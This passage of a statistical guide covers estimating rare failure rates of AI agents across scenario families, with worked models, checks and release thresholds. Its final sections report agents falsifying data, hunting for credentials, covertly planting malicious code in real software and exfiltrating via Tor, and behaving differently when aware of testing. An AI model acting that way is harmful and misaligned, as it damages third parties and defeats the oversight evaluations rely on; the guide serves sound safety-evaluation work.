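where $\hat p_j$ is the pooled estimate, $\sigma_j$ is the standard error of the observed rate, and the analyst chooses $D$.

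They tested the rule on the batting averages (the share of attempts that produce a hit) of 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 attempts to predict the rest of his season. Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, started at .400 and hit .346 afterwards. Full shrinkage predicted .290 for him, and the capped version predicted .351. But the cap also limits shrinkage for results that are extreme only by luck. Thurman Munson started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards, and the cap lowered his prediction from .244 to .218, making it less accurate. In theory, the cap reduces the largest expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, while keeping 80% of the total improvement from shrinkage.

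The choice of standard error matters a great deal when incidents are rare. The failing family in outcome A has an observed rate of 6% and a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, so with $D=1$ its estimate can't fall below 2.6%. A standard error based on the average rate of 0.3% is 0.8 points, which would raise that floor to 5.2%. For a family with one incident in outcome B, the standard error based on the average rate gives a floor of 1.2%, so the cap would undo most of the pooling even though bad luck is a good explanation for the incident.

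A better floor is the lower end of the family's own exact interval, which is 1.3% after three incidents and 0.05% after one. This would raise the estimate at $s=1{,}000$ from 0.57% to 1.3% in outcome A and change nothing in outcome B. No such rule can raise the estimate for a dangerous family that happened to have no incidents in testing, since its observed rate is already below the average.

### Heavy-tailed family effects

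A heavy-tailed population gives much more probability to families far from the average. The usual choice replaces the normal distribution in the logistic model with a Student-t distribution:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_j)=\mu+\tau z_j, \qquad z_j\sim\text{Student-t}(\nu).$$

The degrees of freedom $\nu$ set how heavy the tails are. The tails are heavy at $\nu=4$, and the distribution is almost normal for large $\nu$.

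To see how the tails affect the shrinkage, consider the most probable log-odds for a family after the test. They satisfy

$$y_j-n_jp_j=\frac{z_j}{\tau}\ \text{ (normal)}, \qquad y_j-n_jp_j=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{(\nu+1)z_j}{\nu+z_j^2}\ \text{ (Student-t)}.$$

The left side is the observed number of incidents minus the number expected at a rate of $p_j$, and the right side is the pull towards the average. The pull keeps growing with distance in the normal model, but in the Student-t model it peaks at $z_j=\sqrt\nu$, two units from the centre when $\nu=4$, and then weakens.

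Suppose that the typical family fails in 0.1% of runs and that $\tau=1$. If a family has three incidents in 50 runs, its most probable failure rate is 1.1% in the normal model and 3.9% in the Student-t model with $\nu=4$. If it has one incident in 50 runs, the rates are almost the same, 0.24% in the normal model and 0.23% in the Student-t model.

Gaver (1985), in *Discrepancy-Tolerant Hierarchical Poisson Event-Rate Analyses*, developed models of this kind for machine failures, including those of pumps and valves in nuclear plants. He found that four degrees of freedom worked well in practice, but he set that number by hand rather than estimating it from the data. He also noted that a heavy-tailed model shrinks estimates close to the average slightly more than a normal model does, which is why the Student-t estimate after one incident is lower than the normal model's. Under a heavy-tailed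 model, he added, the equation for a unit's failure rate can have two solutions.

The second effect appears, for example, if $\tau$ is 0.3 instead of 1. The posterior for the family with three incidents then has one peak at 0.13% and another at 3.2%. Either the family has an ordinary failure rate and was very unlucky, or its rate is far out in the tail. The posterior mean lies between the peaks and describes neither possibility well, so the developer should look at the whole distribution.

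The forecast for untested families also depends on the tails. With a typical rate of 0.1% and $\tau=1$, the chance that a new family fails in more than 6% of runs is about 1 in 60,000 under the normal model and 1 in 140 under the Student-t. Twenty families are too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Polson and Scott discuss a more flexible version, in which every unit has its own scale. In the logistic model it would be

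$$\operatorname{logit}(p_j)=\mu+\tau u_j z_j, \qquad z_j\sim\text{Normal}(0,1),$$

with a heavy-tailed prior on each $u_j$. A small $\tau$ keeps most families together, and a large $u_j$ lets one escape. They simulated 50 effects, of which 45 were zero and the others ranged from 1 to 5. The likelihood for the common scale was concentrated near zero, because the few real effects could get large values of $u_j$. They warn that the best single estimate of $\tau$ can collapse to zero in such problems, as the heterogeneity did in outcome B, so the model needs a full Bayesian fit. A family without incidents provides almost no information about its own $u_j$.

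### Quiet and prone families

A two-group model assumes two kinds of family. A share $\pi$ of families are prone and fail at rate $p_1$, and the others are quiet and fail at the much lower rate $p_0$. After $y$ incidents in $n$ runs, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a family is prone:

$$P(\text{prone}\mid y,n)=\frac{\pi\,p_1^{\,y}(1-p_1)^{n-y}}{\pi\,p_1^{\,y}(1-p_1)^{n-y}+(1-\pi)\,p_0^{\,y}(1-p_0)^{n-y}}.$$

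Suppose that 5% of families are prone and fail in 6% of runs, and that the rest are quiet and fail in 0.01% of runs. The average rate is then 0.31%, close to the average in outcomes A and B.

A prone family has a $0.94^{50}=4.5\%$ chance of passing all 50 runs, and a quiet one has a 99.5% chance. Fifty clean runs therefore multiply the odds that a family is prone by about 0.046, which lowers the probability from 5% to 0.24%.

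| Result | Probability that the family is prone | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 5% | 0.31% |
| No incidents in 10 runs | 2.8% | 0.18% |
| No incidents in 50 runs | 0.24% | 0.024% |
| One incident in 50 runs | 60% | 3.6% |
| Two incidents in 50 runs | 99.9% | 6.0% |

The jump after a single incident is much larger than in the beta-binomial model, which gave 1.15% at $s=50$. With only two possible rates, one incident is strong evidence for the higher rate.

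Ten clean runs are weak evidence that a family is quiet. If a developer tested 100 families with ten runs each and saw no incidents, the expected number of prone families under the model would still be nearly three. But that result has only a 9% chance under these assumptions, so it would also be a reason to doubt that 5% of families are prone.

### How the answer depends on the assumed rates

The developer doesn't know the prone rate. The next table changes it and keeps the other assumptions.

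| Assumed prone rate | Prone, after 10 clean runs | Prone, after 50 clean runs | Prone, after one incident in 50 | Expected rate after one incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 76% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 6% | 2.8% | 0.24% | 60% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 0.56% | practically zero | 0.2% | 0.05% |

If prone families fail only 1% of the time, 50 clean runs are only weak evidence that a family is quiet. The last row shows how much a wrong assumption about the prone rate can distort the estimate. At a prone rate of 20%, a prone family should have about ten incidents in 50 runs, so a single incident counts as evidence that the family is quiet. The model then gives it an expected rate of 0.05%, although the observed rate is 2%. Giving each group a range of rates, such as its own beta distribution, reduces this problem but adds parameters.

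The quiet rate matters just as much when there is one incident. With the prone rate back at 6%, the probability that the family is prone is 94% if quiet families fail in 0.001% of runs. That probability falls to 60% if they fail in 0.01% of runs, 14% at 0.1% and 5.6% at 0.3%. A developer would need about 30,000 clean runs of quiet families to show that the quiet rate is below 0.01%.

This is why the 60% figure can't simply be applied to outcome B. Three families have one incident each, and the model would give each of them a 60% probability of being prone. The estimated average over all 20 families would be 0.57%, nearly twice the observed rate. A single rate of 0.3% for every family makes outcome B about 250 times as probable as this two-group model does. For outcome A, the two-group model gives a probability about 160 times as high as the single rate does.

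### Why a few incidents can't fit the model

The data in outcome A confirm that one family is different, but they don't determine $\pi$, $p_1$ and $p_0$ precisely. The best fit is a prone share of 5.3%, a prone rate of 5.7% and a quiet rate of zero. Any prone rate from 2% to 12%, with a suitable share, makes the outcome at least a third as probable as the best fit does. So does any quiet rate up to 0.1%.

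Outcome B can't even establish that two groups exist. It is only 1.7 times as probable if all families fail in 0.3% of runs as it is if 38% of families fail in 1% of runs and the rest never fail. If the prone share is zero, the prone rate doesn't affect the fit.

In outcome C, the data limit only the share of families that would have had an incident in 50 runs. With 20 clean families, the 95% upper bound on that share is 13.9%. If quiet families never fail, the upper bound on the average failure rate is 0.35% when prone families fail in 1% of runs, 0.87% when they fail in 6%, and 2.8% when they fail in 20%.

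The developer should therefore treat at least the two rates as assumptions and try several values. The share can have a prior, such as Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%. If the rates are 6% and 0.01%, outcome A leaves the expected share at about 5%. Outcome C lowers it to 2.6%, and the expected rate in a new family falls from 0.31% to 0.16%. If the developer had fixed the share at 5%, outcome C would not have changed the forecast for a new family.

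### Rare drug reactions

Drug regulators use two-group models on tables much like the results of a very large agent test. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects, and analysts look for combinations of drug and reaction that appear more often than expected. William DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) applied a two-group model to reports collected by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table covers 1,398 drugs, and most of its cells contain zero or one report.

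For each cell, the model compares the number of reports $N$ with the number $E$ expected if drug and reaction were unrelated:

$$N\sim\text{Poisson}(\lambda E), \qquad \lambda\sim\pi\,\text{Gamma}(a_1,b_1)+(1-\pi)\,\text{Gamma}(a_0,b_0).$$

The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare events, and $\lambda$ is the true ratio of actual to expected reports. One gamma distribution can represent ordinary combinations and the other unusual ones. Each allows a range of ratios, unlike the two fixed rates in the earlier example.

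The model prevents tiny counts from dominating the list. A cell with one report where 0.01 were expected has a raw ratio of 100, the same as a cell with 100 reports where one was expected. The FDA says it uses a later version of DuMouchel's method, the Multi-Item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, because simple reporting ratios don't adjust for small counts. This version shrinks the ratio based on one report far more than the ratio based on 100.

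Even two groups may be too few. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection*, examined reports on 46 reactions to statins, a class of cholesterol drugs. The observed ratios had peaks at zero and near one, with several smaller peaks above one. They propose a mixture with as many gamma components as the data support. In their simulations, it detected unusual combinations at least as well as existing methods and estimated effect sizes more accurately.

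The peak at zero includes combinations that can't occur, which statisticians call structural zeros. Agent tests can contain them too. If an incident means sending money, a family that gives the agent no payment tool can't produce one. Including such families in the pool would lower the estimates for all the others, so testers should leave them out of the model and report them separately.

The drug-safety model has five population parameters, which developers can't estimate from three incidents in 20 families as one could from a table with many cells and millions of reports. The precedent supports using this form of model for agents, but a developer with a small test would have to supply most of the parameter values.

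### Letting a family leave the pool

An exchangeable-or-not model, usually shortened to EXNEX, pools most families but allows any of them to be analysed alone. Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed it in 2016 for basket trials, which test one drug on patients with several types of cancer. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* sets out the equations, which for failure rates become

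$$\operatorname{logit}(p_j)\sim\begin{cases}\text{Normal}(\mu,\tau) & \text{with probability } w,\\ \text{Normal}(m_j,v_j) & \text{with probability } 1-w.\end{cases}$$

The top line is the ordinary pooled model. The bottom line gives the family a fixed prior, with mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $v_j$, that doesn't depend on the other families. Unlike the two-group model, EXNEX doesn't assume that unusual families resemble one another. The comparison recommends setting $w$ to 0.5 for every group, because trial designers rarely know how likely a group is to be different.

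A simplified version with beta distributions shows how the exclusion works. Suppose the pooled families have a mean rate of 0.3% and a prior strength of 1,000, and $w=0.5$. The table compares two priors for an excluded family, the flat prior and Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5%.

| Incidents in 50 runs | Flat prior: chance of exclusion | Flat prior: estimate | Beta(1, 19): chance of exclusion | Beta(1, 19): estimate |
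|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.32% | 24% | 0.56% |
| 1 | 14% | 0.85% | 62% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 96% | 7.4% | 99% | 5.7% |

Both versions prevent pooling from lowering the estimated failure rate of outcome A's failing family to 0.57%. With the flat prior, the estimate is even higher than the observed 6%, because that prior gives high failure rates a fairly high probability.

For a family with one incident, the result depends largely on the prior for excluded families. The flat prior spreads its probability over every rate up to 100%, so it gives a single incident a low probability, which makes the model more likely to keep the family in the pool. An analyst who chooses a vague prior to be neutral therefore makes exclusion less likely. The result also depends on the weight $w$. With 20 families, $w=0.5$ means expecting ten of them to be unlike the rest. At $w=0.95$, the family with three incidents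 has only a 54% chance of exclusion under the flat prior.

Analysts can also estimate the weight. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* gives it a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior in a model that compares drug toxicity in two populations. In an agent test with three incidents, the estimated weight would stay close to the developer's prior.

### The dispute over subgroup trials

*Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations* (Berry, Broglio and colleagues, 2013) made the case for pooling in basket trials by comparing a separate trial for each patient group with a single trial that pools the groups. But if the drug works in only one group, pooling pulls that group's result towards the others and makes the trial less likely to detect the effect. Outcome A is the closest parallel to this situation, because one family differs from all the others.

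Freidlin and Korn objected in the same year that the outcomes of such trials contain too little information to show whether pooling is appropriate. The hierarchical model did not work well in their simulations with ten or fewer subgroups. They concluded that simple pooling may be useful when there is a strong reason to expect the same effect in every subgroup. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) acknowledges that pooling can make an ineffective treatment look effective in some groups, and adds that drugs often work in only some of the cancers tested.

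EXNEX partly answers the objection by letting a group with a clearly different result leave the pool. The answer is only partial because the evidence that a group is different comes from the same sparse outcomes. In the table above, that evidence is clear after three incidents, but after one incident the conclusion depends on the priors.

Another reply is to simulate the trial beforehand to estimate how often a design would go wrong. *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)* (Wojciekowski, 2026) demonstrates software that applies EXNEX to a trial in sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue, and simulates a planned trial under several assumptions about which groups respond. An agent developer could simulate 20 families, one of them prone to failure, and count how often each model's estimate for that family falls below the threshold for human approval.

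The two errors have different consequences in clinical trials and agent tests. In a trial, pooling that makes a poor result look better may lead doctors to give patients a useless drug. In an agent test, overstating the failure rate of a scenario family that rarely fails leads only to extra runs or approvals, so a developer should worry more about pooling that hides a family prone to failure.

### Regression on scenario features

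All of these models wait for incidents to reveal which families are different. If testers know what makes a scenario risky, they can put it in the model:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_j)=\mu+\beta_1x_{j1}+\beta_2x_{j2}+\tau z_j, \qquad z_j\sim\text{Normal}(0,1).$$

Here $x_{j1}$ might be 1 if the agent has access to credentials and 0 otherwise, and $x_{j2}$ might mark tasks that the agent can't complete within the rules. Each coefficient $\beta$ is a change in log-odds. The model shrinks each family's estimate towards the rate predicted for families with the same features, so families with no credentials and few or no failures no longer pull down the estimate for a family with credentials.

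*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* illustrates this with kidney scores from 157 healthy volunteers, which tend to fall with age. The only 55-year-old volunteer scored −0.01, while the regression line gives −1.46 at that age. The formula in the chapter shrinks the volunteer's score towards the line, to about −0.45. For a new 55-year-old with no measurement, most statisticians would use the line's value. Likewise, a feature-based model predicts an untested family's failure rate from its features, whereas the other models can only draw a rate from the whole population.

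The strength of the evidence a test can provide about a feature depends on how many families have incidents. For example, four of the 20 families might provide credentials. If the one failing family in outcome A is among those four, the incident rate is 1.5% with credentials and zero without. But a family picked at random would be one of the four 20% of the time, so this is weak evidence that credentials matter. If all three failing families in outcome B are among the four, the evidence is stronger, because three families picked at random would all provide credentials only 0.35% of the time. Outcome B can therefore provide more evidence about a feature than outcome A, even though both have the same number of incidents.

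In both cases, maximum likelihood gives an infinite coefficient, because no family without credentials has had an incident. A prior such as Normal(0, 1.5), which gives 95% probability to odds ratios between 1/19 and 19, keeps the estimate finite. With so few incidents, the developer should vary that prior as well.

Testers also have to choose the features before seeing the results. If they record ten unrelated features, each present in four families, there is an 89% chance that the failing family of outcome A has at least one of them, so finding such a feature afterwards is very weak evidence that it explains the failure.

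The equation assumes that each feature multiplies the odds separately. If the baseline failure rate is 0.01%, and credentials and an impossible task each raise the odds tenfold, a family with both features fails in about 1% of runs. An agent might instead misuse credentials only when it has no permitted way to finish the task. The model would then need a term for the combination, and the suite would need families with both features, with each one alone, and with neither.

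Missing features can also make the rest of the model look wrong. Gaver warns that how analysts use explanatory variables can change the apparent shape of the population. An unrecorded difference, such as whether the instructions state what is out of scope, could make an otherwise ordinary set of families look heavy-tailed or split into two groups. When a family stands out, its scenarios are worth reading before adding another parameter. Even with good features, the model should keep the term $\tau z_j$, or it will treat all families with the same features as identical.

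### Choosing a model

The numbers of families in this guide are rough and are based on how many prone families a test is likely to include. If 5% of families are prone, a test with 20 families includes one prone family on average, while a test with 200 includes about ten, which is enough to estimate how common prone families are.

| Families | Incidents | Known features | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
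| Fewer than about 10 | Few or none | None | Separate estimates, with pooled estimates at several fixed values of $s$ |
| About 20 | None | None | The standard pooled model, with a two-group model at several assumed rates as a check |
| About 20 | Several, mostly in one family | None | EXNEX or a heavy-tailed model, with a floor from the family's own exact interval |
| About 20 | Several, spread over families | A few, recorded before the test | Regression on those features, with informative priors on the coefficients |
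| Hundreds | Dozens, in many families | None | A two-group or larger mixture, with most parameters estimated |
| Hundreds | Dozens, in many families | Several | Regression on features, with heavy tails or a mixture for the remaining differences |

A developer should choose the main model before the test and use the others as checks. In medicine, *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* likewise recommends that companies justify in detail why the pooled groups are similar, show how the results change with the strength of pooling, and set criteria in advance for when pooling is appropriate.

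When the models lead to different decisions, running more tests in the disputed families often takes less effort than building a better model. For a family with one incident in 50 runs, the Student-t model estimated a failure rate of 0.23% and the two-group model 3.6%, on opposite sides of the 1% threshold for human approval. In the original two-group model, 50 more runs without an incident would lower the probability that the family is prone from 60% to 6.5%, and 100 such runs would lower it to 0.3%. If the family fails in 6% of runs, 100 more runs would almost certainly produce another incident.

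## Checking the model and reporting the result

A fit can pass every convergence check and still describe the agent badly. The next checks compare the model with data, starting with the one that takes the least work.

### Comparing the results with simulated tests

In a **posterior predictive check**, the analyst draws a set of failure rates from the posterior, simulates a complete test with them, and repeats this several thousand times. If the real test looks unusual among the simulated ones, the model is missing something.

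The first comparison is between the total number of incidents in the simulated tests and in the real one. With the Normal(0, 1) prior on the log-odds, the most probable shared failure rate after outcome C was 0.52%. At that rate, only about one in 180 tests of 1,000 runs would have no incidents. If nearly all the simulated tests contain incidents and the real one contains none, the prior has outweighed the data.

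The next comparison is how the incidents spread over the families. Two useful summaries are the largest count in any family and the number of silent families, meaning those with no incidents. To separate the spread from the total, the analyst keeps only the simulated tests that have as many incidents as the real one. With three incidents and an average rate of 0.3%, the models from earlier sections give these results:

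| Model | All three in one family (19 silent) | Two in one family (18 silent) | Three different families (17 silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate everywhere | 0.24% | 14% | 86% |
| $s=1{,}000$ | 0.5% | 18% | 82% |
| $s=50$ | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| $s=5$ | 68% | 29% | 3% |

Outcome A is a bad result for the first two models, and outcome B is a bad result for the last one. With only three incidents, the two summaries (the largest number of incidents in any family and the number of families with none) always agree. With a dozen they can differ. If one family had many incidents but few families had none, that would suggest one prone family and a low rate in the rest.

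Fixing the total number of incidents makes the check much more sensitive to clustering. Under complete pooling with a flat prior, about 4% of all simulated tests have a family with three or more incidents, compared with 0.24% of those with exactly three incidents in total. The percentages differ because the posterior includes failure rates well above 0.3%, and tests simulated at those rates have more incidents, so three are more likely to fall in the same family.

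Passing the check is weak evidence for a model, partly because the check uses the same data the model was fitted to. For example, outcome A passes at both $s=5$ and $s=50$.

The analyst can run the same check inside a family. If the failing family has five scenarios with ten runs each, and every run is equally likely to fail, all three incidents would fall in the same scenario only 3% of the time. If the observed incidents did, the model needs a separate level for scenarios.

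### Predicting families left out of the fit

Another check is to fit the model to part of the data and predict the rest. Setting aside ten runs from every family tests predictions for families the agent has already attempted. To test the forecast for a new family, the analyst has to remove all 50 runs of one family, fit the model to the other 19 families, predict the removed family's number of failures, and repeat this for each family. A model that predicts well for families it was fitted to can still predict badly for a new one.

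Rare incidents barely affect the usual scores for predictions. Suppose the true rates match outcome A, with 6% in one family and zero in the others. A model that always predicts "no incident" is right in 99.7% of runs. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, is hardly more informative. Lower is better, and the score is 0.00300 for a model that puts the failure rate at zero everywhere, 0.00299 for complete pooling, and 0.00286 for partial pooling with $s=50$.

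The logarithmic score is better for this purpose. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result, so the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With few incidents, though, the score depends on very little data. If the analyst leaves out the failing family in outcome A, the model is fitted to 950 clean runs. With a Beta(1, 99) prior on the average rate, it gives the missing family a 1.7% chance of three or more incidents at $s=5$, 0.5% at $s=50$ and 0.02% at $s=1{,}000$. The last figure counts against $s=1{,}000$, but the comparison rests almost entirely on one family. In outcome C, whichever family is left out is clean, so the model that predicts the lowest rates gets the best score, even if those rates are far too low.

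In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made a prediction of this kind from a randomised trial. They gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks and let about half of them use language models. They chose a hierarchical model by cross-validation, which scores models on data left out of the fit, and then predicted the effect on a similar task that nobody had attempted. They estimated that the success rate would be 1.42 times as high with language models (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Five tasks are too few to estimate well how much such tasks differ, so the interval probably depends a good deal on the prior for that difference.

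### Testing the whole procedure on invented suites

The most demanding check is to simulate test suites with known failure rates, analyse each one exactly as the real data were analysed, and count how often the intervals contain the true rates. Some suites should include a failure-prone family of scenarios and others should not.

We can calculate the answer exactly for a simple version of the model. Suppose each suite has 20 families with 50 runs each and an average failure rate of 0.3%. In one kind of suite, one family fails in 6% of runs and the others never fail. In the other kind, every family fails in 0.3% of runs. The analyst fixes the average at 0.3% and computes a 95% interval for the highest of the 20 rates.

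| Analyst's assumption | Prone family: interval contains the worst rate | Prone family: interval too low | Equal rates: interval contains the worst rate | Equal rates: interval too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s=5$ | 95% | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| $s=50$ | 58% | 42% | 5% | 95% |
| $s=1{,}000$ | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Each value equally probable before the test | 80% | 19% | 20% | 80% |

Intervals that are too high and intervals that are too low need separate counts. When all families are alike, the intervals are usually too high, because each version of the model assumes that the families differ. That error leads only to unnecessary caution. When there is a prone family, an interval that is too low can lead to the release of a dangerous agent. At $s=50$, the interval is too low whenever the prone family has fewer than three incidents in its 50 runs.

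A real check should use the developer's full model, priors and number of runs per scenario. The invented suites should also include complications that the developer suspects, such as grader errors or scenarios that always end the same way. With 1,000 suites, the analyst can measure coverage near 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

Published simulations don't replace this check, because they mostly measure coverage for an average. Pilditch simulated suites of 20, 50 or 100 items, with ten runs each and a prior strength of 10, and found about 80% coverage for 94% intervals. Coverage was 78% for averages of 5% or 95%. He attributes the shortfall to small samples and to the model's indirect estimate of the population average.

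The second explanation seems able to account for nearly all of it. His software's intervals are for the average over the tested items, but he compared them with the average of the population he drew those items from. In Milletarì and Kundu's formula, the variance between items, $v$, equals the variance from run to run, $q/10$, when $s=10$. The true error is therefore about $\sqrt2$ times what the intervals allow for, and a 94% interval should contain the population average about 82% of the time. An analyst who presents the average over tested families as a forecast for new ones makes the same mistake.

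When the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%, none of Pilditch's intervals contained it, because neither of his models allows those values. The estimates were wrong by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on average, which is about twice the average failure rate in outcome A.

### A report on outcome A

After these checks, a developer can report the result in a fixed format. Suppose the failing family in outcome A consists of paying invoices that arrive by email. The entries below use a Beta(1, 99) prior on the average rate and equal prior probabilities for $s=5$, $s=50$ and $s=1{,}000$. All intervals are rounded 95% credible intervals.

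| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw counts | Invoices: 3 incidents in 50 runs. Each of the other 19 families: 0 in 50. |
| Model and priors | Beta-binomial, with the priors above |
| Average over the tested families | 0.32% (0.08% to 0.7%) |
| Failure rate in a new family of the same sort | 0.5% expected (practically zero to 5%) |
| Failure rate in the worst tested family | About 1% to 12% |
| Deployment mix with 5% invoices, as in the test | 0.32%, or 32 incidents in 10,000 runs |
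| Deployment mix with 40% invoices | 2.0% (0.4% to 5%), or 200 incidents in 10,000 runs |
| Deployment mix with no invoices | 0.08% (practically zero to 0.4%), or 8 incidents in 10,000 runs |
| Range over the six combinations of priors | Invoices: 3.3% to 5.4%. Each clean family: 0.02% to 0.12%. |

The full report would list all 20 families by name, with the number of scenarios in each, and attach the complete sensitivity table. A decision-maker also needs a summary in words, such as this one:

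> The agent did serious harm in 3 of 1,000 test runs, each time while paying invoices that arrived by email. We estimate that it does serious harm in about 5 of every 100 invoice tasks, though the true number could be as low as 1 or as high as 12. We saw no harm in the other 19 kinds of task, where our best estimate is about 1 in 1,000 runs. The total risk depends mainly on how many invoices the agent handles. We recommend human approval for every invoice payment.

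The recommendation is well supported, because the probability that the failure rate for invoices exceeds 1% is about 96%. But a reader could easily draw other conclusions that the data don't support:

| Unsupported claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The agent fails in 0.3% of runs." | This holds only if customers use the agent in the same mix as the test. With 40% invoices, the estimate is 2%. |
| "The other 19 kinds of task are safe." | There is nearly a 30% chance that at least one of them has a failure rate above 1%. |
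| "Without invoices, the agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs." | The estimate is 0.08%, but the interval reaches 0.4%. |
| "No kind of task fails more than 12% of the time." | The interval covers only the tested families. |

All of the figures also depend on the assumptions that the grader missed no failures and that the agent behaves in real use as it does in tests. The report should state both assumptions next to the numbers.

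### What developers and institutes report now

Published reports on AI agents rarely contain all of these items. A reader can analyse only some of the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

The most useful counts come from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to earlier agents. OpenAI replayed each task up to its final step, had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol complete it, and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73. If the tasks are independent, the 95% intervals for the flag rates are roughly 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol. Astra had 53% fewer flags than Sol, and this changed only to 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested. This simple sensitivity analysis can't account for cases where a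 model recognised a test without mentioning it.

The total number of failures can fall while one kind becomes more frequent. Milder flags fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others use, more often in its simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. The two reports can both be right, so a comparison of two versions needs counts for each family of failures.

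The system card reports other results without the number of runs. In simulated office work, Astra's rate of destructive actions was 0.0%, but a reader can't calculate an upper bound without knowing how many runs there were. The rate of service disruption was 0.0% without a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation and 0.3% with one. If the 0.3% was a single incident, there were about 330 runs, and seeing no incidents in that many runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.9%. In that case, the apparent increase could easily be chance.

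A large number of runs can also mislead when they all come from one scenario. The outside tester Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. In 20,000 more runs, with a prompt explaining the harm that false data would do, Astra falsified nothing. These figures give precise failure rates for one task, but by the formula for effective runs, 20,000 clean runs in a single family count as only about 42 independent runs towards the average over all families when $s=5$. Apollo also warned that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often mentioned being tested.

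The system card reports that in AISI's supply-chain test, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The rates differ by a factor of 30, so a count is hard to use without the exact wording of the instructions. The settings also matter. Souly and colleagues report that in this evaluation they generally ran Astra at maximum reasoning effort and mostly started it from a summary of earlier work. They also switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

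OpenAI revised the card six days after publication to add that a test without failures does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. That caveat is correct, but the number of runs and an upper bound on the failure rate would show how strong the evidence from a particular zero is.

Hong and colleagues come closer to the format above. They report that 4 of 77 participants with language models and 5 of 76 without them completed the core sequence of tasks, and they give the statistical model's estimate and the forecast for a new task separately. They also tried other statistical models, which gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks.

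### Setting a threshold for release

A developer can calculate the highest acceptable failure rate by dividing the number of incidents they are willing to accept by the expected number of runs. If they expect 10,000 runs a month and will accept at most 50 incidents, the threshold is 0.5%. The agent is ready for release if the upper limit of its estimated failure rate, under the expected deployment mix, is below that threshold.

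In outcome A, with invoices at 5% of use, the estimate of 0.32% is below the 0.5% threshold, but the upper limit of 0.7% is above it. The true average has roughly a one in seven chance of exceeding the threshold, so a developer who compared only the estimate with the threshold would accept that risk without stating it. If human approval stops every harmful invoice payment, the upper limit for the remaining tasks is 0.4%, and the agent passes. This result applies only to the 19 tested kinds of task, since a new kind could have a much higher rate.

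Before the test, the developer should check that a perfect agent could pass. With 1,000 independent runs, even a result with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, so no agent could meet a threshold of 0.1%. The developer should also check that a good agent has a reasonable chance of passing. If release requires 1,000 runs without a failure, an agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs will pass only 37% of the time. The developer may accept this for the sake of caution, or plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

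The upper limit is the right figure when the developer must show that the risk is acceptable, but the posterior mean is better for routine cost comparisons. Suppose human approval costs \$1 per run and prevents incidents that cost \$500 each. Approval is worth paying for when the expected failure rate is above 0.2%, so invoice payments need it and the clean families don't. This calculation no longer works if a single incident could ruin a customer, because the average cost is then a poor guide to what the developer can tolerate.

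### When one incident is enough

Some incidents call for investigation whatever their estimated rate. They include any harm that would be unacceptable even once, any effect on people or systems outside the test, and any route to harm that the testers had not considered. Testers would be wrong to wait for more of these incidents just to estimate their frequency. Reading the record of a run also takes little time, and it may show that the task was broken or that the grader was wrong.

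AISI's response to an incident in July 2026 is a good example of acting before the failure rate is known. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run of the evaluation and isolated the machines. For AISI, it was enough that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new. Only a later review established that it had occurred in ten of 122 runs.

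A new kind of incident also casts doubt on earlier clean results, because the people who graded those runs weren't looking for it. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. A developer in the same position should regrade its old records before using them as evidence of a low failure rate or as the source of a prior.

The investigation should look for why failures happen as well as how often. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so Järviniemi and colleagues examined whether it believed those people were simulated and therefore fair targets. They analysed the record of that run in detail, separately from their test of 100 scenarios.

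If a developer writes a new family of scenarios because of an incident, the original incident should not count towards that family's failure rate, because including it would bias the estimate. Adding it to 50 runs without a failure would give an observed rate of about 2%, even if the agent never repeated the failure.
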